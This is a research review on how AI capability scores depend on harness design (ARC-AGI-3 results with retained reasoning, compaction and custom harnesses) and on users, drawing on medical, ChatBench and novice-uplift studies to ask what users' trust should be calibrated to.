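### Retained reasoning and compaction

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's staff found this odd for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, so they read its attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness.

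The first is that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Before replying, OpenAI's models write reasoning that the user doesn't see. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol could look back at its moves and the short notes that went with them, but not at the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn. The second is rolling truncation, in which the harness deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model also lost its early observations.

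OpenAI replaced both with retained reasoning, which keeps the private reasoning in the conversation, and compaction, which summarizes a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. With these two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

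OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize largely accepted the point. François Chollet, its co-founder, distinguished harnesses made for the benchmark from general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out the former and allowed the latter. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", which he thought acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. (The article's headline comparison has a parity issue of its own. It sets OpenAI's 38.3%, from the public games, against Claude Opus 5's official 30.2%.)

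ARC Prize now tests models in two ways. Its standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter uses the developer's own features for managing context, such as retained reasoning and compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) gives results for both. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. The better-known figure of 99.9% comes from the adapter at high effort, two levels below maximum, where the standard harness gave 54.8%. Each score comes from a single run, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% may well be chance.

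With the adapter, reasoning effort also hardly affected the score. In the standard harness, the score fell from 62.7% at maximum effort to 38.6% at medium. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that with the adapter the score was 98.4% at medium and still 96.7% with reasoning switched off. A model with its reasoning switched off should have little private reasoning to retain, so much of the gain at that setting probably comes from how the adapter keeps the history of the game.

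A later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, narrowed the gap a little. In November it scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% with the adapter, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

### Custom harnesses

Other teams changed much more than memory settings. NVIDIA ran Claude Opus 5 in AVO, an agent system originally built to speed up code for graphics processors. AVO keeps a lasting memory of earlier attempts and results, and its supervisor can steer the main agent toward another strategy when progress stalls. For the games, NVIDIA kept the agent and built a new interface, based partly on ideas from another team's ARC-AGI-3 harness. The system completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games, for a score of 100%.

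The model's official score is 30.16%, which ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports for high reasoning effort only, because there was little time for testing. NVIDIA warns against treating the 70-point difference as AVO's contribution, since the reasoning setting and much of the test setup also differed. The games were different too, and ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. In March, *ARC-AGI-3* called the public games materially easier, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder.

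*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program. It tests the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with Schema. The team ran every game once, used a higher reasoning effort to rerun those that scored below 80, and kept the better result, which somewhat favors the harness.

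| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | retained reasoning and compaction | public | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema | public | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | official test | semi-private | 30.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | AVO | public | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | standard | semi-private | 62.7% |
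| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | provider adapter | semi-private | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | standard | semi-private | 70.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | provider adapter | semi-private | 100% |

### Restored memory or added ability

Someone who thinks capability is fixed in the model can accept every result in this table. On that view, the standard harness withheld the model's usual memory, much as a dark room stops Kevin from telling vases apart. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, so the standard harness tested GPT-5.6 Sol in conditions it had not been trained for. The two settings give the model no information about the games. The human testers also kept their memories, and ARC Prize says it tries to give people and AI systems the same test. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would probably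 do badly too.

On the other reading, the adapter supplied part of the ability. The standard harness already lets the model keep notes, since the instructions in *ARC-AGI-3* include the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn". Working out what to keep is arguably a large part of learning an unfamiliar game, and the adapter makes that much less necessary. Models also differ in how well they perform without the adapter. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned the games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track what was happening, which may partly explain its higher score.

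For the adapter, the first reading is more convincing. A model that scores 98.6% when it can see its own earlier work has evidently figured the games out, and a setting that merely preserves that work is unlikely to be the source of the ability. The standard harness still measures how well a model learns when it has to manage its own notes. The second reading is stronger for Schema, because its designers supplied a method of writing a theory, testing it, and then planning with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with better memory and 95.35% with the method, though the model still wrote the programs itself.

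The people who build these harnesses disagree about this too. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness and thinks this shows "how much intelligence gets left on the table without a harness". That wording implies that the intelligence was already in the model. NVIDIA got practically the same score with the same model but concludes that "long-horizon capability is a property of the full system".

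An experiment could separate the two readings of the adapter. OpenAI published only the joint effect of its two settings on the score, so a first step would be to run all four combinations of reasoning kept or discarded and history compacted or truncated. The more informative step is to change what fills the memory. In games short enough to fit, a tester could give the model the complete record of its observations, moves and reasoning, with no summary at all. If the score matched the adapter's, storage alone would explain the gain. If the score was much lower, the summarizing would be doing some of the work. (A small difference would mean little, since OpenAI notes that a fuller context can slightly impair performance.)

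The tester could also swap summaries between models. Suppose a weak model scores 10% with its own summaries and 80% with summaries that a strong model wrote while playing the same levels. Then much of the understanding of the game is in the summaries, and whatever writes them deserves part of the credit for the score. If the weak model stays near 10%, the summaries are useful only to a model that could already play.

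A third test would use Donoway and colleagues' measure, which distinguishes eliciting an ability from teaching it. Researchers could train a model to keep better notes on unrelated games and then return it to the standard harness. If a handful of examples closed most of the gap, the model was probably able to take good notes all along. If it took thousands, the adapter had been making up for a skill the model lacked.

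The results of these experiments would not change what either system does. A customer whose product retains reasoning gets the resulting performance, whether the memory was restored or added. ARC Prize's policy fits this view. ARC Prize says that the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions" and reports their results separately.

### What users could learn about a pair

The main objection to this view is that it leaves users with nothing general to learn. With 20 models and 10 harnesses there are 200 profiles, and every release adds more. Someone who has watched Claude Opus 5 finish every game in AVO knows little about how it would do in a plain chat window. Lee and See's operators could learn from experience because their machine stayed the same from week to week.

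How serious this is depends on how models and harnesses combine. One can split the score of model *m* in harness *h* into four parts:

$$\text{score}(m,h)=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_h+\gamma_{mh}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is what the model adds in any harness, $\beta_h$ is what the harness adds to any model, and $\gamma_{mh}$ is the effect specific to that pair. If $\gamma_{mh}$ were always close to zero, people could learn about models and harnesses separately, and 30 figures plus the average could replace 200. Zhang and colleagues argue that $\gamma_{mh}$ is too large to ignore on long tasks, partly because changing the harness can reverse the ranking of two models.

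The reply is that people always use a model through a particular system. A programmer who uses Claude Code needs to know how well Claude Code works, and the score of the same weights in SEAL is of no use to them. The lawyer needs the score for the product they use. People rarely use more than a few such systems, so they can ignore the other profiles. The objection is also weaker for short tasks, which Zhang and colleagues leave out of their thesis. When a user asks one question and gets one answer, the harness has fewer chances to lose information or recover from a mistake, so experience with one product may well carry over to another.

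This is a good reply, but it requires people to know which system a published score describes, and they often don't. Constantin found that the widely repeated comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, 99.9% against 7.8%, used the adapter for one and the standard harness for the other, and that The Next Web, which published the correction, had also printed the comparison. Even the summary table in ARC Prize's *Results* lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in a single column, without naming the harness for either.

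Calibrating trust to the pair also requires users to be able to tell which model and harness they are using. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will end up behind the API. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a technique that outsiders wrapped around GPT-3 and which OpenAI later built into its o1 model. On this view, a developer who makes such a change while keeping the product's name has replaced one system with another. Users whose trust was calibrated to the old system would then trust the new one too little, and might see no sign that it had changed.

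## The view that capability depends on who is using the model

Two lawyers can get different results from the same model in the same chat window. Suppose the 60% in the earlier example is an average, and one lawyer always pastes in the contract's definitions clause and gets 75%, while a colleague leaves it out and gets 45%. If both expect 75%, the first lawyer's trust is calibrated, but the colleague trusts the model too much.

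On this view, a person's trust should match what people like them get with the prompts they actually write. For a group of users *g*, the reference score is an average:

$$r(g,m)=\mathbb{E}_{(t,c)\sim g}\big[p(t,m,c)\big],$$

where the average runs over the tasks that the group brings to the model and the configurations, above all the prompts, that it produces. Harding and Sharadin's deployment-specific ability instead assumes the best prompt that the product allows.

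The argument for using the average is that people have to decide whether to believe the answer their own prompt produced, and a score that depends on a prompt they would never write is a poor guide to that answer. How much this matters depends on how far ordinary users' results fall below the model's test results, and experiments suggest that the gap can be very large.

### The medical trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant received up to two of ten scenarios and played the patient, for example a student who suddenly gets a very bad headache at the cinema. They named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right choice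 for every scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants chatted with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants but did significantly better at naming conditions, with 47% according to Heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.

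The scoring may overstate the models' accuracy somewhat. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong guesses. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had more chances to be right. But the researchers also checked what the models had told participants during the conversations, which shows where the information was lost.

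| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Averaged over the three models, about 26 points disappeared before the model had named anything relevant. At least another 34 disappeared between the model's messages and the participant's final answer. (Command R+ was the worst of the three alone and the best in conversation, though the differences in conversation are within the margin of error.)

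The earlier loss came partly from what participants left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and participants mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One participant given the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two participants given a brain hemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one added that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

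The later loss occurred when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their answers, 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions. One participant explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

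Even so, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes. Whether this is overtrust depends on whether one judges it against GPT-4o's 94.7% or against the results they had just achieved with the model.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well participants did. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but the scenarios in which they did well were not the ones in which people did well. A reference score meant to describe a group of users therefore probably requires recruiting members of that group, or at least learning from their conversations.

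### What the model told users in ChatBench

Medical scenarios are long, and a patient may not know which details matter, but Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, found a similar gap with questions that fit in a few lines. They took 396 questions on math, physics and moral judgment from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test. In their main study, 650 online workers each answered three questions alone and nine with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, without being told which. They had to send the chatbot at least one message but could otherwise use it as they liked, and they earned ten cents for each correct answer. The researchers also put every question to each model 50 times with no person involved.

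A model's accuracy on a question when it answered alone was a poor predictor of how well users did with its help. The correlation was about 0.45, but it would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if users' results had been further draws from the model's own answers.

The most informative questions are those that GPT-4o got right in all 50 attempts alone. In more than 300 conversations, a user had one of these questions and still gave the wrong answer. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. In nearly two thirds of the failures, then, the user never received the answer that GPT-4o produced every time in the test. (The 36% covers only conversations that ended in a wrong answer, so it is not GPT-4o's accuracy with users, which was much higher.)

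The most likely cause is how users wrote their prompts. In 69% of these conversations, the user's first real prompt was not a close copy of the question. People often asked something related and left out information the model needed. One test question asks which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 does not round to 500 to the nearest hundred. A user who asks only how to round to the nearest hundred will probably get a correct explanation but no answer, and may then apply the explanation wrongly.

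Users' prompts sometimes helped as well. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model alone got right less than 10% of the time but that a user answered correctly with its help. GPT-4o had supplied the correct answer in 49% of those conversations. Across all questions with enough data, users with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone on 57% and better on 15%. Users with Llama-3.1-8b did worse than that model alone on 39% and better on 44%, partly because they caught some of its mistakes.

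Some of the apparent effect of users comes from how researchers test models. The models' average scores differed from users' results by 21 points when the models had to answer with a single letter, as many leaderboards require, and by 10 points when they could answer freely. Someone who believes capability is fixed can fairly say that a better test removes about half the difference. But even with free answers, GPT-4o's scores differed significantly from its users' results in four of the five subjects.

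### Novices with several models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The 57 participants had little or no background in biology. They worked on eight sets of tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet, and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to the models raised adjusted accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Users did much better here than in the medical trial, where chatbots gave people no advantage over a search engine.

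Even so, the novices often scored lower than the models they were using did alone. On LAB-Bench, a test of skills for biology research, the novices scored 42.2% and the models 60.5%. On a test of molecular biology, the figures were 25.3% and 49.2%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, where aided novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. This is weak evidence, because a few participants found questions from that test online.

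Zhang, Knight and colleagues suggest that the novices may have relied on the models too little. Most tried to verify the models' answers, which is generally sensible but may not help someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Participants could also switch between models and compare their answers, so the 17% describes what a novice can do with a set of models rather than the profile of any one model.

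### Results with newer models

The medical trial ran from August to October 2024, and ChatBench's models also date from 2024. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what newer models could do, but doubt that higher scores on medical tests will necessarily lead to better results for users. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of either experiment with 2026 models and real participants, so we don't know how large the gap is today.

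There is some indirect evidence that it persists. Philippe Laban and colleagues compared giving a model all the information in one prompt with spreading it over several messages, as people tend to do. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss in accuracy from spreading it out shrank only from 39% in earlier models to 33% in models from GPT-5 onward. Laban suspects that real users would cause larger losses, because the simulated users in these tests never changed their minds. One of the medical trial's authors writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer models sorting patients by urgency point to the same problems.

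Other researchers think such studies can make models look worse than they are. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) responds to a report that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. In that test, the model had to choose a lettered answer and could not ask questions, which is not how people use a health chatbot. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both exam-style prompts and patient-style messages, and they blame the format for the failures. This is a good reason to distrust exam-style scores, whether high or low, but no patients took part, so the experiment cannot show what real patients would have left out.

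A much larger Chinese trial of 6,360 people, listed by Veeva as *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, may help. Participants in the chatbot group answer a medical question unaided, then again with DeepSeek's V3 or R1. The results do not appear to be out yet, and those models are also old by late 2026.

### The circularity problem

If researchers accept this view and use each group's results with the model as the reference score, that score will depend partly on how much the group trusted the model, which is what the researchers want to judge.

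Two colleagues might each get 50% of some questions right alone, while a model gives both of them the correct answer 80% of the time. One adopts every answer and gets 80%. The other thinks the model is right only half the time, ignores it and gets 50%. If trust is compared with the joint score of user and model, the skeptic's trust is perfectly calibrated, because they expected 50% and got 50%, even though the model gave them the right answer 80% of the time. By this standard, anyone who distrusts a model enough to ignore it will seem to have judged it correctly if their own accuracy matches the accuracy they expected from the model.

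The joint result mixes quantities that need separating. Write *a* for how often the model gives the correct answer in a user's conversations, *s* for how often the user ends up right when it does, and *b* for how often the user ends up right when it doesn't. Then

$$\text{joint result}=a\,s+(1-a)\,b.$$

*s* is 1 and *b* is 0 for the colleague who adopts everything, and both are 0.5 for the skeptic. Trust mainly affects *s* and *b*, while *a* is the same for both people. Therefore *a*, the accuracy of the answers the model gives to people like that user, is a better reference score for a user's trust.

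ChatBench records both what the model told each user and what the user finally answered, so researchers can distinguish failures that look the same from the joint result alone. In 36% of the roughly 300 failures with GPT-4o, the user had the correct answer on the screen and did not use it, which may reflect undertrust or carelessness. In another 21%, the model's answer was wrong, and a user who followed it may have trusted it too much. Some workers also answered each question alone before consulting the chatbot. With its help, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

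GPT-4o gave no clear answer in 43% of the failures, and a researcher must decide whether a sound explanation with no final answer counts as a success for the model. The percentages also depend on the judgment of another copy of GPT-4o, which the researchers used to classify the conversations.

The same correction makes a large difference in the medical trial. The models named a relevant condition in roughly 69% of conversations, and participants named one in fewer than 34.5%. Someone who expected the chatbot to mention a relevant condition two times in three would be about right by the first figure but would badly overtrust it by the second. Even the 69% figure is an imperfect guide to how far a patient should trust each suggestion, because most of the conditions that the models named were wrong.

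Using *a* doesn't entirely remove the circularity, because trust also affects what people type. One participant in the medical trial apparently held back symptoms to test the model's suggestions against them. A suspicious user may also get a better answer by asking a follow-up question when a more trusting user might stop at the first answer.

One way to prevent this is to fix the model's answers in advance. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes one such experiment, in which 46 physicians each worked through 16 dermatology questions with a model's answers, some of which the researchers knew to be wrong. A physician's trust could not change those answers. But the physicians also could not write their own prompts, so the design leaves out what makes capability depend on the user.

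A compromise would be to measure the model's accuracy in conversations with half of a group and use that as the reference score for the other half. The prompts would then be typical of the group, and no one's trust would be judged against a score it had affected.

### Whether it is still a profile of the model

Someone who thinks capability is fixed in the model can reply that the medical trial exposed a missing ability. Doctors don't expect patients to arrive with a complete list of relevant symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's vague worry and a usable description of the problem the "preformulation gap", and notes that doctors close it by asking questions. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, doctors' diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases. A model that never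 asks whether a headache came on suddenly is worse at diagnosis, just as a doctor who could work only from a written summary would be.

This reply is partly persuasive. A model that asked good questions and explained its answers clearly would probably perform more equally across users. But its performance would still depend somewhat on the user, because people forget things, misread questions and give up early, and in many tasks the model has no obvious sign that anything is missing.

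It may be possible to separate the user's contribution from the model's. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, did so with data on 667 people and the same two models as ChatBench. They found that how well people solve problems alone and how well they do with AI are distinct abilities. People who are better at inferring what others think and know did better with AI but not alone. A simple model of this kind gives the probability *P* that a user succeeds as

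$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\kappa_u+\alpha_m-\delta_t,$$

where $\kappa_u$ is the user's ability to work with AI, $\alpha_m$ is what the model contributes and $\delta_t$ is the difficulty of the task. If this held exactly, $\alpha_m$ would be the same for every user. A developer could publish one figure for the model, and each group could adjust it for its own skill.

However, how much a model helps its users can differ from how well it scores alone. Riedl and Weidmann found that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 points and Llama-3.1-8b by 23. In ChatBench, GPT-4o beat Llama-3.1-8b by 25 points when the models worked alone, but its users beat Llama's by only 5 to 9 points. People can learn rather little about a model from a joint result that barely changes when a much weaker model replaces it. A hospital deciding whether to offer patients a chatbot should still look at the joint result, because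 it cares about what patients end up doing, but a patient deciding whether to believe an answer needs to know how often such answers are right.

Scoring a model separately for each group of users also requires deciding which group a person belongs to. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which medical students got 77.5% of diagnoses right with a language model and 32.4% without one. Medical training may explain why they gained so much more than the public did in Bean and colleagues' trial, but the two trials also used different cases. Even a score for medical students may be too broad, since if half of them get 80% right and the rest get 40%, a reference score of 60% is wrong for all of them.

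Researchers also can't easily avoid this by giving each person their own profile. ChatBench has nine answers per person with the chatbot. For someone whose true accuracy is 60%, an estimate from nine independent answers has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and splitting the answers by kind of task would make the estimates even less precise.

People also get better at using models. In a sample of Claude conversations from February 2026, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about 3 points within the same narrow kinds of task, and about 4 after also controlling for the model, country and type of use. Claude judged which conversations had succeeded, and people who had tried it and given up were no longer in the sample, so practice may explain only part of the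 difference. But if the lawyer who gets 45% learns to paste the definitions clause, they will get 75% from the same model. Compared with a reference score from their old prompts, their expectation of 75% would then count as overtrust even though it had become accurate.

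## The view that users should not be calibrated to a capability at all

The views so far differ on which performance figure a user's trust should match. Other researchers propose goals that shift some of the burden from the user to the system. Chiou and Lee (2021), in *Trusting Automation*, want machines that respond well to the people they work with. John Lee also co-wrote the 2004 account of calibrated trust. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, want models whose successes people can predict.

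### Responsivity

Most research on calibrated trust assumed supervisory control, in which a person watches a machine do a well-defined job and decides when to step in. Chiou and Lee think this assumption is becoming outdated, because automation is becoming more capable and organizations less hierarchical. People increasingly work alongside machines, each affects what the other does next, and their goals can conflict. Chiou and Lee therefore argue that designers should aim neither to maximize trust nor to calibrate it, but to help it develop as person and machine work together, partly by making the machine responsive.

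In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee define responsivity as the ability to anticipate what people need and respond usefully in varied situations. A responsive machine detects when its user has missed something, adapts to how that person works, and states its limits when they matter instead of leaving them to a terms-of-use document. In the medical trial, a responsive chatbot would have asked both participants with the terrible headache whether it had come on suddenly.

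An experiment in Chiou's dissertation, *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience* (2016), supervised by John Lee, gives a fuller example, although Chiou calls the quality cooperation. Participants ran a simulated hospital while a software agent ran the one next door. One hospital was busy while the other was quiet, and each could ask the other for staff. The cooperative agent asked for a nurse only if the participant had one available. It granted every request it could when its own waiting room was nearly empty, and half of them when the room was nearly full. The less cooperative agent asked without checking, and it granted half of the requests when its waiting room was nearly empty and none when the room was nearly full.

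In the first experiment, 36 participants granted 36% of the feasible requests from the cooperative agent and 23% of those from the less cooperative one. The less cooperative agent treated more patients in its own hospital, but the two hospitals together treated slightly fewer than with the cooperative agent. Scoring the agents by how many patients each one treated would have favored the worse partner, so calibrating people's trust to that score would not have helped.

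There is much less evidence about responsive language models. *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* acknowledges that a relational view of trust is hard to test until someone finds a way to measure it. *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems* (Lee, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) presents a rating scale for this purpose. Users rate, for example, how often a machine detects information they have missed and how much that matters for the task. In the accompanying experiment, people search hundreds of news documents for a terrorist threat with help from either a more or a less responsive language model. In the pilot, the more responsive version got higher ratings, but the researchers had not yet reported whether it helped people find the threat.

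### The human generalization function

Vafa and colleagues start from the fact that people choose what to use a model for. Nobody can try every question, so people see a few answers and infer what else the model can do. The human generalization function describes these inferences. Write

$$b(x\mid x',m)$$

for a person's belief that model *m* will answer question *x* correctly, after seeing how it answered a different question, *x′*. If someone sees a model solve an algebra problem and then gives it a 70% chance on a calculus problem, *b* is 0.7. The best model, on this proposal, is the one that lets people make the most reliable inferences about where it will succeed.

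These beliefs matter because they affect which questions the model gets. Adding the configuration *c* to Vafa and colleagues' formula, one can write a model's performance in use as

$$\text{performance in use}(m)=\sum_x h(x\mid m)\,p(x,m,c),$$

where *h* is the share of the model's work that consists of question *x*. A benchmark gives every model the same questions, so *h* is the same for all of them. In use, a more impressive model may get harder questions, including some that it can't answer.

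Suppose the lawyer has 100 questions about leases and can answer all of them correctly without help, but slowly. Two models answer them with the following accuracy.

| Kind of question | Number of questions | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice periods | 40 | 90% | 95% |
| Tax | 20 | 10% | 95% |
| Deposits | 40 | 10% | 50% |

The lawyer sees the older model fail on tax, so she uses it only for notice periods and gets 4 wrong answers. The newer model does well on notice periods and even on tax, so she assumes it can handle deposits too, gives it everything, and gets 2 + 1 + 20 = 23 wrong answers. She saves time but has 19 more errors, even though the newer model is better on every kind of question.

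The lawyer could also avoid these errors by knowing the newer model better. A lawyer who knew about its weakness and kept the deposit questions would get 3 wrong answers, fewer than with the older model, and would answer 40 questions by hand instead of 60. In Lee and See's terms, the lawyer's trust lacked functional specificity. So the example supports teaching users the model's profile, if it has one, as much as it supports making models more predictable.

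To study how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey that collected 18,972 responses. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. Most random pairs of questions changed no one's estimate, since few people think that knowledge of a TV sitcom bears on arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, an early language model, to find pairs that would change people's beliefs, and used more of those.

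People's inferences were fairly predictable. BERT could often predict from the text of two questions whether a belief would change. It also predicted that wrong answers would change beliefs more often than right ones (46% of the time versus 32%).

Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to score eight models on 500 sampled pairs of questions. With *y* equal to 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, each pair earns

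$$\ell_\alpha=y\,b+\alpha\,(1-y)(1-b),$$

so belief counts in the model's favor when it is right, and doubt does when it is wrong. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much wrong answers matter. The researchers divided each model's total by the most it could have earned, which gives a score between 0 and 1.

When right and wrong answers mattered equally, GPT-4 came first with 0.569, and Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, came last with 0.466. This weighting fits a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be right. GPT-4 still came first at a threshold of 90%. At 99%, where a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, Alpaca came first with 0.392 and GPT-4 last with 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

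The reversal is less impressive than it sounds, since the gap is only 0.013 and the beliefs are BERT's estimates. The 99% score also depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong, and on those questions they gave both models, on average, a little over a 60% chance of being right. Because each total is divided by its own maximum, making fewer mistakes barely raises a model's score. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions wrong and people give it a 61% chance of being right on those, while another gets 20 wrong and people give it 63%. The second model scores lower, even though its users face only a third as many errors.

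### Later experiments on what people infer

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, attribute these mistaken inferences to people's assumption that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. On 414 school math problems, ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how difficult people found each problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on the harder ones, although difficulty affected these predictions only about half as much as it affected their predictions of another person's success.

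In a second experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether a human or the AI should do a task. Humans did better on the easy tasks, 78% to 66%, and the AI did better on the hard ones, 66% to 23%. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds of task. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15% did, and the share who made the best choice rose from 55% to 73%. The AI's success rates were the same in both conditions, so a developer may be able to make a model's successes easier to predict without changing what it can do.

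The same habit can produce undertrust. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents answers from a parenting chatbot that had misunderstood the question. All the answers were equally useless, but only some were mistakes a reasonable person might make. After seeing the less reasonable mistakes, 39% of participants chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% after the more reasonable ones, even though most of the chatbot's answers were very useful.

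People also carry beliefs about an AI from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI, with scripted outputs and a separate, fixed accuracy on each task, for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Participants who finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the AI began the next with 3 to 4 points more. Within a task, they revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, requires. An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), likewise found that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing otherwise.

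These results are a problem for anyone who wants users to learn a capability profile. Even when the profile was fixed and had only three entries, people blurred the entries together and learned them slowly. But Biswas and colleagues scripted their AI, and Dreyfuss and Raux used ChatGPT 3.5, an old model, for the math problems. There doesn't seem to be a published ranking of 2026 models by how well people can predict them.

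### Deciding when to accept an answer

A user must still decide whether to act on what a chatbot says, however responsive it is. The participant whom GPT-4o told to lie down in a dark room needed to know whether that advice was right. Any judgment about that is an expectation about the model's performance, and it can be too high or too low.

Chiou and Lee's best reply is that the system can help with this decision when it comes up. If a chatbot warns that it can't rule out a brain hemorrhage without knowing how the headache began, the patient doesn't need to know its average accuracy on headaches. This reply makes a fixed profile less important, but it only works if the warnings are reliable.

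*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) gives some reason to doubt models' estimates of their own capability. The researchers asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate. These models had their reasoning switched off, and newer ones may judge themselves better. But checking such estimates still means comparing them with how often the model succeeds, which is calibration applied to the model's estimates instead of the user's.

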